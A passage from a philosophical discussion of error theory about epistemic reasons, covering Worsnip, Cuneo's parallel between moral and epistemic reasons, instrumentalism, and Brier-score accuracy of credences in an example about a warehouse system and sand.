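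An error theorist about epistemic norms holds that no reasons for belief apply regardless of the believer's goals. This goes further than Willoughby, who thinks people usually do have reasons to follow evidence and includes a mistake about reasons in his explanation only for cases like Max's. Worsnip considers the denial of epistemic reasons a radical break with ordinary thought. Someone who asks what reason there is to expect a pandemic to end by next summer wants evidence, and would think they had been misunderstood if told that the belief was comforting.

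The error theorist can still accept most of what this debate has established about the sand. Mathematically, credences of 0.5 and 0.5 are closer to the truth than 0.6 and 0.6 by the Brier score. The error theorist can also say that credences of 0.6 and 0.6 are incorrect by the standard of accuracy, just as moving a king three squares is incorrect by the rules of chess, without thinking that every agent has a reason to meet that standard. An agent that trades on its credences still has a practical reason to avoid sure losses. But the error theorist denies that the warehouse system ought to correct its credences about sand when it wants nothing that the correction would bring.

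The philosopher Terence Cuneo has argued that it is hard to reject moral reasons and still accept epistemic ones. Some people reject moral reasons because such reasons would have to apply to everyone, whatever they want. Cuneo points out that epistemic reasons seem to have the same feature, so anyone who rejects moral reasons on this ground should reject epistemic reasons too. Those who find it incredible that nobody has any reason to believe what the evidence supports can instead conclude that the feature is no objection to either kind of reason.

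Instrumentalists can avoid the parallel by saying that epistemic reasons do depend on goals. But they then have to agree with the error theorist that an agent has no reason to make her idle credences accurate.
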